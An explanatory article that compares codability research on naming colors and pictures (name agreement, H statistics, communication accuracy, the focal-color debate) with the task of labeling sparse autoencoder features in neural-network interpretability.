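# Codability research and the labeling of learned model features

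## What codability is and how model features get their labels

Codability is the ease with which speakers of a language can put something into words. Most English speakers call the color of a fire engine "red" without a pause, but they hesitate over a murky blue-green, add qualifiers and disagree with one another. Psychologists began to measure this difference in the 1950s with color chips (small painted samples) to find out whether the words available in a language affect what its speakers remember.

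Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks such as today's language and image models, have since taken up a similar task. They can break a network's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, and they then try to give each pattern a short verbal label. Some patterns are much easier to label than others. Few published works connect the two lines of research, so most parallels between them are inferences rather than findings.

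### Features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence, through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron. A feature is a pattern that the trained network represents internally and that is more or less active depending on the input. It may be a single neuron, but more often it is a direction, meaning a fixed mix of many neurons. The feature is active to the extent that the activations contain that mix.

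Single neurons are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on seemingly unrelated inputs, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, and any one neuron takes part in several. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, cites superposition as a reason not to read individual dimensions directly.

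For example, suppose a network with two neurons stores three patterns as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The first neuron registers the horizontal part of each arrow, and the second registers the vertical part. So the first neuron responds to all three patterns (with values 1, −0.5 and −0.5), and the second responds to two of them (with values of about 0.87 and −0.87). Neither neuron stands for anything a person could name, although each arrow might. The network loses little this way as long as the patterns rarely occur together.

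A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover the arrows. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, and a and b are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The trained SAE thus gives an approximate decomposition of the activations into feature directions, each with its own strength, which is how *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) uses it on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Training minimizes

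L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction. The other term penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also multiplies each entry of f by the length of that feature's direction, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate doesn't reduce the penalty. Other designs enforce sparsity directly. For example, the SAE in the robot study has 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 most active at each step.

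This loss favors short, accurate sums, and none of its terms refer to words or people. Researchers hope that short sums will use parts a person would recognize. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* calls the resulting features "highly monosemantic", meaning that each stands for one thing. Closer inspection of individual features only partly supports that description.

### How a feature gets a label

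An SAE's features are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where the feature is active. They usually keep the top-activating examples, the inputs on which it is most active, and look for what these have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for checking feature labels, gives two easy cases. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to track mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to track misspellings.

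A person can label perhaps a hundred features. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144, so the explainer (the person or model that writes the labels) is now usually a language model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which traces how training examples shape a language model, describes a simple version of this procedure for an SAE with only 32 features. For each feature, the researchers retrieved the 15 responses with the highest activation, asked GPT-5 which characteristics or stylistic patterns they shared, and used its answer as the label.

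A label can fit the examples it came from and still be wrong. For example, "mathematics" fits the top examples of a feature that is active only on calculus, but it wrongly implies that the feature is also active on geometry. Researchers therefore test each label by having a scorer, again a model or a person, use it to predict when the feature is active. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model writes the explanation and a second tests it on passages that the first did not see.

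A feature's label depends as much on how researchers choose the examples as on who reads them. Kim and colleagues divided each feature's activating examples into four bands by strength and took five from each. If a feature fired most strongly on legal contracts and more weakly on any formal prose, its top 15 examples would suggest the label "contracts", while examples from all four bands would suggest "formal writing".

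### Where codability comes from

The concept of codability grew out of a debate over the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that the structure of a language shapes how its speakers think. The psychologist Eric Lenneberg thought the idea was worth testing but found the evidence for it unsatisfactory. In *The Language of Experience*, Lenneberg and Roberts (1955) objected that Whorf never specified which kinds of linguistic fact should go with which kinds of behavior, so nobody could say what would count as evidence against his claim. They asked for simple hypotheses stating that when a linguistic condition C changes, some nonlinguistic behavior K changes with it.

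Lenneberg had proposed codability as such a condition in 1953. Codability varies from color to color within a single language, so an experimenter can study its effects among English speakers alone, without comparing cultures. He chose one set of color chips with good English names and another set without them. He also remarked that colors with good names appear in our surroundings much less often than colors that are hard to label.

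Color suited the purpose because people everywhere see it, languages divide it up differently, and three measurements (hue, brightness and saturation) are enough to place any color among the others. Lenneberg and Roberts contrasted it with "justice", whose referents would need so many measurements that no one could easily compare what two cultures mean by the word. An experimenter can also specify a color chip exactly without using a color word.

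The same authors gave a reason why naming has to lose information. People can distinguish several million colors, but no known color vocabulary has more than a couple of thousand words, so each name must cover a group of colors. They reasoned that English speakers shown a hundred shades of light from white to dark gray would use about four terms, apart from an occasional "Oxford gray" that other speakers do not reliably repeat. The groups have fuzzy edges. Many also have what Lenneberg and Roberts called a focus, a cluster of shades that almost always get the same name. The focus need not be in the middle of the group. For English "blue", it is near the edge of the range of colors that people call blue. If speakers cannot agree on the most typical example, the word has no focus.

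Brown and Lenneberg (1954) introduced a way to measure codability in *A study in language and cognition*. Gibson outlines the method in his MIT lecture slides, *Color language*. Participants named each color chip as quickly as they could, and the experimenters measured how much the names agreed. A color was codable if people named it quickly, used a short name, and agreed on that name. In a separate task, participants saw a color, waited, and then tried to find it in an array. Codable colors were easier to recognize.

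*Scope of Message Planning*, a study of how speakers prepare sentences, describes codability as the ease of conceptual and linguistic encoding. Researchers now usually measure it by how much speakers agree on a name, using the entropy of the names they give, which is zero when everyone gives the same one. The study also distinguishes two reasons for disagreement, which a raw count of different names does not separate. Speakers may be unsure what they are seeing, as when they call an insect stinging a man's arm a "bug", "bee" or "wasp". They may also recognize it clearly but have several English words for it, as when they call someone stealing a painting a "burglar", "robber" or "thief".

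The same problem arises with feature labels, because one explainer may write "typos" and another "spelling errors" for the same pattern. Kim and colleagues allow for this by splitting each explanation into phrases and grouping phrases of similar meaning before they score agreement among three explainers.

Speed of naming is a less direct measure of codability. Lachman, Shaffer and Hennrikus found in *Language and cognition* that the time people take to name a picture depends on how much they agree about its name, but also on how common the word is, how early in life people learn it, and how long ago they last named the picture. People may therefore be slow to name something because the word is rare, even if the thing is easy to describe.

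Later researchers also distinguished three things that "codability" can cover: agreeing on a name, using it to communicate, and using it to remember. In 1964 DeLee Lantz and Volney Stefflre introduced a measure of the second, communication accuracy, which is how often another person can pick out the right item from the description alone. It doesn't always match agreement. Everyone may call a color chip "green", but the word is little help to a listener choosing among forty greens. A phrase that only one speaker in a hundred thinks of, such as "old copper roof", may lead the listener straight to the right chip. Whether either description helps the speaker recognize the chip a minute later is a separate question.

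### Chips and features

In interpretability, the feature corresponds to the color chip, the explainer (or annotator) to the namer, and the other features in the SAE to the other chips in the array. Agreement among explainers resembles name agreement, and a scorer's success resembles communication accuracy, though memory has no obvious counterpart. Kim and colleagues come close to this comparison when they treat each explainer as an independent coder, as in qualitative research, and take agreement among coders as a sign of reliability, but the link to color naming remains an inference.

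The comparison with color naming is seriously limited because a person naming a color sees the chip, whereas an annotator never sees the feature, only a sample of texts selected by some rule. A bad label may mean that the feature has no name in ordinary language, but it may also mean that the sample was unrepresentative or that the annotator missed something in it. An experimenter can check a color name against the chip's hue, brightness and saturation. A feature also has an exact specification, but in the model that Kim and colleagues studied it is a direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and nobody can check a label by comparing it directly with that direction.

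Kim and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with all 16,384 features of one SAE, trained on a layer of Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9b. They sorted some features by hand, and a classifier sorted the rest based on their judgments. By this count, between 45% and 51% of the features had labels that matched the examples. Most failures were classed as "noisy activation", meaning that the examples showed no coherent pattern. The explainers missed an actual pattern in far fewer cases.

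The percentages are rough. The experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 (where 1 is perfect) against a reference set that one of the authors compiled with a language model's help, while the classifier's scored only between 0.23 and 0.29. The ordering is more reliable because it also holds in the labels the experts gave by hand, which include 61 judgments of noise and 20 of a missed pattern across the three sessions. However, the tool steered the experts toward ambiguous features, so even these counts do not describe the SAE as a whole.

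A feature marked "noisy" may still have a pattern that can be named. "Noisy" means that an expert found no pattern in at most 20 snippets of text, and experts can change their minds. For feature 10361, the explainers had converged on "missing". One expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. A second look revealed the pattern in paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Another expert wanted to write new sentences to test whether a feature would respond, which a fixed set of examples does not allow. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some noisy features may respond to several distinct things, or may be easier to identify from their effect on the model's output than from the inputs that activate them.

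A label can also look right until someone compares the feature with its neighbors. Feature 13256 was active on the word "state". Feature 13143 was active on "station", "static", "Stanford" and apparently every other word beginning with "sta" except "state". Each explanation was faithful when an expert read it alone. Only comparing the two revealed the gap, which Kim and colleagues count as a defect of the SAE. The label "words beginning with 'sta'" is enough to distinguish feature 13143 from a feature for mathematics, but distinguishing it cleanly from feature 13256 as well requires adding "except 'state'".

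The result also depends on the people or models involved. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on the small language model Pythia-1.4B in which two models, Qwen and Mistral, took turns as explainer and scorer for the 100 most important features of a standard SAE. The mean score was 0.551 with Qwen explaining and Mistral scoring, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.669 for the same features with the roles reversed.

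A feature is describable if a specified audience can use a label of limited length to pick it out from specified alternatives. Whether a feature has a name therefore depends on the audience, the alternatives, and the number of words allowed.

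## Whether people agree on a name

Name agreement is the usual measure of codability today. Most of the evidence on it comes from picture-naming norms, which pair a set of pictures with the names that a group of people gave them. Psychologists use these norms to choose pictures for experiments on speech and memory. After more than forty years, they still disagree on several points about how to count the names. Anyone who asks a group of people to label a model feature has to make the same choices.

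### How researchers collect and count names

The best-known norms date from 1980, when Joan Snodgrass and Mary Vanderwart published 260 black-and-white line drawings of animals, tools, furniture and other familiar things. *North-American Norms for Name Disagreement* (O'Sullivan, Lepage and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. Forty-two psychology students saw the drawings and wrote down the first name that came to mind for each. Students who could not name a drawing wrote a code: DKO if they did not know the object, DKN if they knew the object but not its name, and TOT if the name was on the tip of their tongue. The most common name for a picture is called its modal name.

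Recent norms are collected in much the same way. Van Hoef, Lynott and Connell (2024), for example, tested 60 British adults online for *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English*. Participants pressed the space bar as soon as a name came to mind. The photograph then disappeared, and they typed the name, or "DK" for "don't know". The researchers grouped different spellings, so that "chiwawa" counted as "chihuahua". They kept answers that looked obviously wrong, because nobody had named these photographs before, so there was no established answer to check against. They reasoned that if several people take a computer mouse for a helmet, the picture may well look like one.

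Researchers then usually report two numbers. Percent agreement is the share of people who gave the modal name. The H statistic also takes the other names into account:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave name i, and the sum runs over all the different names. Suppose that ten annotators label a feature, and six write "typos", three write "spelling errors" and one writes "informal writing". Percent agreement is 60%, and

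H = 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits

H is 0 when everyone gives the same name and 1 when people split evenly between two names. A value of 1.30 means about as much uncertainty as a choice among two and a half equally popular names. Its maximum is log₂ of the number of people, reached when everyone gives a different name, which is 3.32 for ten annotators.

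H is useful because it reflects how varied the minority's answers are, which percent agreement does not. *Naming in a multilingual context* (Shenoy, Nickels and Krishnan, 2024) gives the example of two pictures with 70% agreement. One has a single alternative name and an H of 0.88, while the other has five alternatives and an H of 1.47. But H doesn't show which names people used. Van Hoef and colleagues compared their photographs of gondolas with an earlier British set and found nearly the same H, 1.66 against 1.60. Most people said "gondola" for the earlier set, but "boat" was the most common answer for three of the four new photographs.

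### Why the kind of picture matters

Agreement varies widely between sets of pictures. Van Hoef and colleagues found average agreement of 66% and an H of 1.38, while two sets of English norms for line drawings both averaged about 85%. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, had 100 people name the 1980 drawings again and found almost the same average agreement as the original norms. But agreement on some items had changed. For example, everyone in the original study agreed on "ashtray", compared with only 60% in the new one.

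In *Norms for a Pictographic System*, Paolieri and Marful (2018) tested pictograms in Spain and found much lower agreement. Pictograms are simple pictures that help people with speech difficulties communicate.

| Pictures | Percent agreement | H | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 line drawings, original norms | 88% | 0.56 | O’Sullivan and colleagues |
| The same drawings, named again | 88% | 0.55 | Antal and de Almeida |
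| 800 color photographs | 66% | 1.38 | van Hoef and colleagues |
| 467 color photographs from another set (BOSS) | 65% | 1.61 | O’Sullivan and colleagues |
| 295 pictograms | 50% | 2.04 | Paolieri and Marful |

People agree less on names for photographs than for line drawings, even though they generally recognize color photographs better. This is partly because photographs show more detail, and people mention it. The box in the BOSS photograph is decorated, so 26% of participants called it a "gift box" and 10% a "decorative box". When O'Sullivan and colleagues counted only the main noun in each name, the gap in agreement between the drawings and the photographs shrank from 23 percentage points to 12.

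The choice of objects probably explains much of the remaining gap. BOSS contains only common objects, while the 1980 set also includes animals, vehicles and body parts. In van Hoef and colleagues' norms, agreement was 71% for natural things and 62% for manufactured ones. The pictograms also show that a simple drawing does not guarantee agreement. Paolieri and Marful started from frequent Spanish nouns and verbs, many of which are probably hard to draw.

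Two pictures of the same thing can get very different scores. A Canadian photograph showed celery lying on its side without leaves, and everyone called it "celery". The British photographs showed it upright with its leaves on, and only about a third of participants said "celery". Others said "parsley", "leek" or "coriander". The difference may partly reflect the two countries, but van Hoef and colleagues also suspect that people know celery better without its leaves. Such large differences are not typical. The team used four photographs of each object, and for 77% of objects the modal name was the same in all four.

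O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that agreement on a name depends on the picture rather than on the concept it depicts. By analogy, an agreement score for a feature depends on both the feature and the sample of texts that annotators saw.

### Why people disagree

Two photographs of ducks show that people can disagree on a name without anyone being wrong. They come from ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs, in each of which about 36 people named the object inside a red box. *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming* (Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2020) reports that 27 people said "bird", 8 said "duck" and 1 said "chicken" for the first photograph, while 33 said "duck" and 3 said "bird" for the second. By the formula above, H is about 0.94 for the first and 0.41 for the second. "Chicken" is wrong, but "bird" and "duck" are correct for both animals and differ in how general they are.

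Eleonora Gualdoni, in the Cognitive Science Society's *What makes a duck a duck?*, suggests that the setting partly explains why one duck gets the specific name and the other the general one. Ducklings are following the second duck, which is a typical scene for ducks. She and her colleagues also averaged a vision model's numerical representations of many objects that people had given the same name, to get a prototype for that name. People disagreed most about objects that were close to several prototypes or not especially close to any.

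O'Sullivan and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement more systematically. For each picture, they compared every name other than the most common one with the object shown. For the BOSS photographs, about 47% of these alternative names were correct but narrower or broader than the most common name, such as "brie" for cheese or "tool" for a chisel. Only 7% were true synonyms. Another 32% were wrong, such as "bagel" for a donut. Most of the rest were personal coinages or words that the researchers could not interpret. The results for the line drawings were similar, with 59% narrower or broader, 6% synonyms and 30% wrong.

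People can also give a wrong name when they see the picture clearly but name a different object in it. In one ManyNames photograph, the box contains both a table and the food on it, and 23 people said "table" while six said "food". In another, five people named a ball instead of the bear next to it. Silberer and colleagues found that this was the most common kind of error, at about 7% of all answers, compared with 4% for mistaking the object for something else.

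H does not distinguish between these cases. Half of the Kannada speakers whom Shenoy and colleagues tested in southern India called a knife "chaku", and half called it "churi". Both words are correct, and H is 1. If half of a group of annotators labeled a feature "calculus" and half labeled it "legal contracts", H would also be 1, although at least one label must be wrong or incomplete.

Some researchers also measure concept agreement, the share of people who identified the right thing regardless of the word they used. This separates disagreement about the word from disagreement about what the thing is. *Distinct Effects of Lexical and Semantic Competition during Picture Naming* used 384 pictures, and only about one in nine of the pictures with low name agreement also had low concept agreement.

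People naming different things is probably a bigger problem for features than for pictures. Every passage of text has a topic, a tone, a grammatical structure and particular words, and nothing marks which of them matters the way a red box marks an object in a picture. Marking the words on which the feature is most active helps, but it does not show whether the feature responds to a word's spelling, its meaning or its place in the sentence. Differences in generality also matter more for features. "Bird" and "duck" can both be correct names for the same animal, but someone who reads the label "mathematics" will expect the feature to be active on more passages than someone who reads "calculus".

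### Choices that change the score

Researchers must decide which answers count as the same name before they can compute agreement. Merging spelling variants is uncontroversial, but practice varies beyond that. In BOSS, "desk chair", "office chair" and "swivel chair" all count as different from "chair", which gives the chair 51% agreement. Everyone used the word "chair", however, so counting only the noun would give 100%. *Presenting new stimuli to study emotion* uses a looser rule of this kind, counting "green apple" as "apple" and "winter gloves" as "gloves".

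Some rules also favor answers that are already popular. Antal and de Almeida changed "signal" and "signage" to "sign" as category names for an arrow because "sign" was the most common response. They kept "plane" and "airplane" separate because both were frequent. There are practical reasons for this, but merging rare answers into common ones can only raise agreement.

In the example of the ten annotators, merging "typos" with "spelling errors" raises agreement from 60% to 90% and lowers H from 1.30 to 0.47. That merger seems reasonable, since the two labels mean nearly the same thing. Merging "calculus" with "mathematics" would also raise agreement, but it would hide a real disagreement about what the feature does. Kim and colleagues faced this choice when they grouped similar phrases from their three explainers. They had to decide how similar two phrases must be to count as one, and that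 decision affects how much agreement they could find.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with people who give no name. Van Hoef and colleagues include "don't know" answers when they calculate percent agreement but not when they calculate H. *Color Image Norms in Mandarin Chinese* does the same. *Timed image naming evaluation for adults (TIME) using BOSS images* leaves them out of both calculations.

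Leaving out "don't know" answers can make a hard item look easy. Suppose that seven of ten annotators see no pattern in a feature's examples and answer "don't know", while the other three all write "legal language". Without the "don't know" answers, agreement is 100% and H is 0, as they might be for a picture of a banana. Counting those answers lowers agreement to 30%. *Bank of Standardized Stimuli (BOSS)* (Decuyper, Brysbaert and colleagues, 2021), which collected Dutch names for 1,397 photographs, therefore reports percent agreement both ways. It warns that a high score may mean only that the few people who answered agreed with each other.

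Dropping wrong answers has a similar effect. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' participants called an accordion a "harmonium", which is a different instrument. If eight people in ten did so and the other two said "accordion", H would be 0.72. Removing the wrong answers would leave only the two correct ones, and H would fall to 0. Shenoy and colleagues report an average H of 0.89 with wrong names and 0.72 without them for pictures of objects, and 0.52 and 0.28 for pictures of actions.

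Researchers may also drop whole pictures. Decuyper and colleagues set aside 208 photographs, or 15%, because too many people did not recognize them, the modal name was wrong, or fewer than 20% of people used it. This makes sense for someone who needs good experimental materials, but the published averages of 71% agreement and an H of 1.2 describe only the photographs that passed. An average over a model's features would be misleading in the same way if researchers first removed those that annotators found incoherent.

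### A procedure for features

No standard exists for measuring name agreement on model features, but one could be based on picture norms. Several annotators should label each feature without seeing one another's answers. Picture norms most often use 30 to 50 people. When Decuyper and colleagues split their participants into two halves of about 25 each, the most common name was the same in both halves for 92% of the photographs they compared. With three annotators, H can take only three values (0, 0.92 and 1.58), which is too few for a precise score. If half of all possible annotators would choose a certain label, three annotators would all choose it one time in eight, and agreement would look perfect.

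Thirty labels for each of the 16,384 features in the SAE that Kim and colleagues studied would total nearly half a million, so human annotators could label only a random sample. Language models could label every feature, but several runs of one model are not independent the way several people are. Even different models may have similar labeling tendencies, because much of their training text is the same.

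Annotators also need two ways to decline to name a feature. "I see no pattern" corresponds to DKO, and "I see a pattern but have no name for it" corresponds to DKN. In the Dutch norms, 8% of answers were DKN and 5% were DKO. The TIME norms had to pool the two because participants answered aloud, so they can't be used to tell whether an item is unrecognizable or recognizable but nameless. That distinction is especially valuable for features, and researchers should report the shares of both answers next to the agreement score.

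The rule for merging labels should be fixed before anyone sees the results, and it should treat synonyms differently from labels that differ in generality. Reporting agreement before and after merging would let readers judge how much the result depends on the rule. Percent agreement should include everyone who saw the feature. H can describe only those who gave a label, as long as the report also states how many did. If that number differs between features, the normalized H that van Hoef and colleagues report makes the features easier to compare.

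A second group of people could then check the labels. For ManyNames, three raters judged whether each name fit the boxed object and whether it referred to the same object as the most common name. Removing the names that failed cut the average number of different names per object from 2.9 to 2.2 and raised agreement from 75% to 80%. For features, raters would judge whether two labels describe the same pattern. The evidence on celery also suggests giving different annotators different samples of the feature's examples, so that agreement is less likely to come from a quirk of a single sample.

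People can still all agree on a label that is wrong. In *Psycholinguistic norms for the dominant and secondary names*, researchers discarded 20 pictures because more than 30 of the 40 Mandarin speakers failed to recognize them. One showed drumsticks, which people took for chopsticks. Such cases are rare in photographs of everyday things. Silberer and colleagues' raters unanimously rejected only 0.03% of the most common names, so a majority is usually a good guide for such photographs.

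Agreement on a name is probably a worse guide to the right label for features than for pictures. Thirty careful annotators who see only a feature's strongest examples may all choose the same label, and that label may be too narrow. Researchers who compile picture norms can catch a shared mistake because they know what the picture shows. Nobody knows in advance what a feature represents, so even a unanimous label still has to be tested by a scorer.

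## Whether a description lets someone else find the right item

A scorer uses a label to find the feature it describes, much as a listener uses a color name to find the color. In the 1960s, psychologists began to measure how well listeners do this, during a dispute over why people remember some colors better than others. Researchers in that dispute compared name agreement and communication accuracy, and found that the two differed greatly in how well they predicted the same memory scores.

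### Memory as a message to oneself

Brown and Lenneberg found that people recognized codable colors more easily. Brown later suggested that someone who sees a color chip names it and can keep repeating the name after the chip is gone, which is hard to do with an image. At the test, the person would look for the chip that best fits the name.

On this account, a name helps if it leads the person who used it back to the right chip, and agreement among speakers is only an indirect sign that it will. Experiments with other chips had also produced results that conflicted with the first ones. According to Lucy and Shweder's *Whorf and His Critics* (1979), these conflicts led Lantz and Stefflre to suspect in 1964 that the measure of codability was at fault. They proposed to treat remembering a color as sending a message to oneself across time. If memory works this way, people should also remember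 the colors they can describe accurately to someone else.

Lantz and Stefflre measured communication accuracy by showing people an array of chips and asking for messages that would let another person pick out each target. They compared this measure with name agreement and the brevity of the names. They used two sets of chips, the one from the 1954 experiment and the Farnsworth-Munsell set, whose colors are less saturated. They also varied the difficulty of the memory test, as the table shows. Each entry is a correlation with recognition, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

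| Chips and measure | One chip, 5-second wait | Four chips, 5-second wait | Four chips, 30-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 chips: communication accuracy | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 1954 chips: name agreement | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1954 chips: brevity | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Farnsworth-Munsell: communication accuracy | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Farnsworth-Munsell: name agreement | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
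| Farnsworth-Munsell: brevity | −0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Communication accuracy predicted recognition better than the other two measures in every column. It did best when people had to remember four chips, which makes sense if people rely on words when there is too much to picture. Name agreement was statistically significant only once, with a correlation of 0.40. When Lantz and Stefflre controlled for communication accuracy, that correlation fell to 0.06, and the one for brevity fell from 0.42 to 0.07. Agreed names had seemed to help memory only because, on that set of chips, they also identified the color somewhat better. A later study found that communication accuracy also predicted memory among speakers of Spanish and of Yucatec Maya.

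Brown objected in 1976 that communication accuracy measures people rather than language, since some people are better at describing or guessing colors than others. Lucy and Shweder were not persuaded, because Lantz and Stefflre had controlled for individual differences. They objected instead that the measure shows whether a description worked but not why.

### Are some colors simply easier to remember?

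By the time Brown raised his objection, most researchers had moved to a different explanation. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages build their basic color terms, such as "red" or "green", around much the same best examples, called focal colors. In 1972 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider proposed that focal colors are easier to name and to remember because they stand out to the human eye. Ease of naming would then be correlated with memory without either one affecting the other.

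Heider showed that focal colors had shorter and quicker names than other colors in 23 languages, although she tested only one speaker of each language. She then gave a memory test to English speakers and to the Dani of New Guinea, whose language has only two basic color terms. Each person saw a chip for five seconds, waited thirty seconds and tried to find it among 160 chips. English speakers recognized 66% of the focal colors and 36% of the others. The Dani found the task much harder, but they too recognized more of the focal colors (26%) than of the others (7%). Since the Dani had no basic terms for most of these colors, Heider concluded that names could not explain the difference, and Brown came to agree with her.

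Lucy and Shweder thought the Dani result showed less than this. A language with two basic terms can still have many ways to describe a color. English speakers often use "peach", "salmon", "lemon" and "sky blue", though none of these is a basic term by Berlin and Kay's criteria. Heider had also measured codability by brevity, which Lantz and Stefflre had already found to be a poor predictor of memory. She did not measure communication accuracy or check whether memory and codability were still related among equally focal colors.

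Lucy and Shweder also suspected that the array made focal colors easier to find. They gave 18 students each target chip and asked them to find its match among Heider's chips while the target stayed in view. The task required no memory, so any difference had to come from the search. The students found 78% of the focal colors but only 65% of the others, and they found the focal ones faster. Even someone with a perfect memory would therefore have scored higher on focal colors. Heider had tried to rule this out by calculating how different each chip was from its neighbors, but she relied on measurements from other tasks and did not detect the problem.

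To make the two groups of colors equally easy to find, Lucy and Shweder removed the chips that students had most often mistaken for a target and shuffled the rest. Focal colors still scored higher, 91% to 74%, so they removed eight more chips. On the final array of 120 chips, the scores were 89% and 82%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Lucy and Shweder then repeated the memory test on this array with 24 new students. After thirty seconds, the students recognized 62.5% of the focal colors and 53.7% of the others, and the difference was no longer reliable. Recognition of focal colors was about the same as in Heider's experiment, and nearly all of the change came from the other colors, where recognition had been 36%. After thirty minutes the gap was wider, at 58% against 42%. It was statistically significant when they compared scores person by person, but not chip by chip.

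Part of the improvement came from how Lucy and Shweder corrected the array. They removed chips that people confused with the targets, and most of those targets were not focal colors. A defender of Heider could fairly object that this made the test easier for nonfocal colors, but the objection supports Lucy and Shweder's main point that a color's score depends on which other chips are in the array. Neither array is the natural one, and neither can show how memorable a color is in itself.

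### Why "flesh" worked and "pink" did not

In their last two experiments, Lucy and Shweder looked for what did predict memory on the corrected array. They first had 22 pairs of students play a communication game in which one student described a chip and the other had up to five attempts to find it. The describer could see the array but could not mention a chip's position or compare it with anything in the room. The partner found the right chip on the first attempt 40% of the time. Chips that partners found more easily tended to be the ones other students had remembered better, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.58.

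That result does not explain the mechanism, but the memory test offered a clue. Some students had noticed that the array contained many greens and few reds, and made up longer descriptions for the greens. These students were among the most accurate. By Lucy and Shweder's rough count, "blue", "green", "purple" and "pink" covered about three quarters of the chips, and "brown", "yellow", "red" and "orange" covered the rest. A single word therefore narrowed the choice much more for a red chip than for a green one.

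Lucy and Shweder measured confusability, the number of other items to which a description also applies. They asked 29 students to describe each target chip in three words or fewer without seeing the array. They then put together a standard description of each chip from the most common phrases. Ten other students then read these descriptions and marked the chip that fit each one best, along with any others that fit.

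People remembered a chip better when the readers picked it correctly more often from its description. The correlation was 0.59 after thirty seconds and 0.63 after thirty minutes. Confusability predicted memory almost as well. People remembered a chip less often when its description fit more chips, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.48 in the expected direction. The number of students who used the same phrase for a chip did not predict how well people remembered it, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.12.

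The two chips with the highest agreement, described as "flesh/peach" and "pink", show why. Lucy and Shweder thought it helped that "flesh" was then a familiar crayon name in the United States. A third chip, described as "light yellow/pale yellow", had much lower agreement.

| | "Flesh/peach" | "Pink" | "Light/pale yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who used the most common phrase (of 29) | 14 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
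| Chips that fit the standard description (average) | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Readers who picked the right chip (of 10) | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Partners who found it on the first attempt (of 22) | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Recognized after 30 seconds (of 18) | 15 | 5 | 16 |
| Recognized after 30 minutes (of 6) | 6 | 2 | 5 |

(The half points come from descriptions with two separate modifiers, which counted half for each.)

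The array contained several pinks besides the target, and only one of the ten readers chose the right chip. People also recognized it less often than almost any other target. Both name agreement and Heider's theory would predict good memory for this chip, because "pink" is a basic color term and the chip was a focal color. The pale yellow chip was not focal and had no single agreed name, but hardly anything else in the array fit its description.

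The fourth row of the table shows a difference that Lucy and Shweder do not discuss. In the communication game, half of the partners found the pink chip on the first attempt, compared with one in ten of the readers who were given only the word "pink". The game also differed in other ways, but the most likely reason is that its describers could see the competing pinks and chose their words accordingly. For "flesh/peach", which had few competitors, seeing the array made no difference. A description may therefore do poorly only because its writer did not know which other items it had to rule out.

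These experiments used only 24 target chips, so the correlations are imprecise. The correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8. The correlation of −0.20 for agreement is still informative, because it makes a true value much above 0.2 unlikely.

A bigger worry is that communication and memory might be correlated for reasons unrelated to words. A chip with near-identical neighbors is hard to pick out, whether from a description or from memory. Lucy and Shweder therefore controlled for how easily people found each chip with the target in view, and the correlations barely changed. They also controlled for focality, and communication accuracy still predicted memory. When they instead controlled for communication accuracy, focality explained almost nothing. In the calculation most favorable to Heider, however, focality's correlation with memory after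 thirty minutes fell only from 0.48 to 0.32, so focality may have some effect of its own over longer delays.

### What later experiments found

Later work has mostly contradicted the idea that focal colors are inherently memorable. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, repeated Heider's study with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic color terms. They found no advantage for focal colors after correcting for response bias, the tendency to choose some chips more often than others regardless of the target. People who are unsure what they saw may guess a typical red or blue, which makes them right more often when the target is typical. The review *Misconceptions about colour categories* describes the claim that English color prototypes are especially salient as a widespread error in the field.

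In *Colour language and colour cognition*, Agrillo and Roberson (2009) returned to the original question of whether colors that are easier to name are also easier to communicate and remember. They tested focal and nonfocal colors against several arrays of distractors. In every array, people communicated focal colors faster, more accurately and in fewer words. But when the distractors were in random order, which is closer to how colors appear in ordinary scenes, people did not recognize focal colors any better than nonfocal ones.

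This is awkward for Heider's account, and it also complicates the idea of memory as a message to oneself. If remembering a color depended only on describing it well, the colors that were easiest to communicate should have been the easiest to remember in every array. But some of Lucy and Shweder's students also pictured the color, and others compared it with something they knew, such as their mother's lipstick. Communication accuracy is therefore best treated as a measure of how well descriptions work, and only sometimes as a guide to memory.

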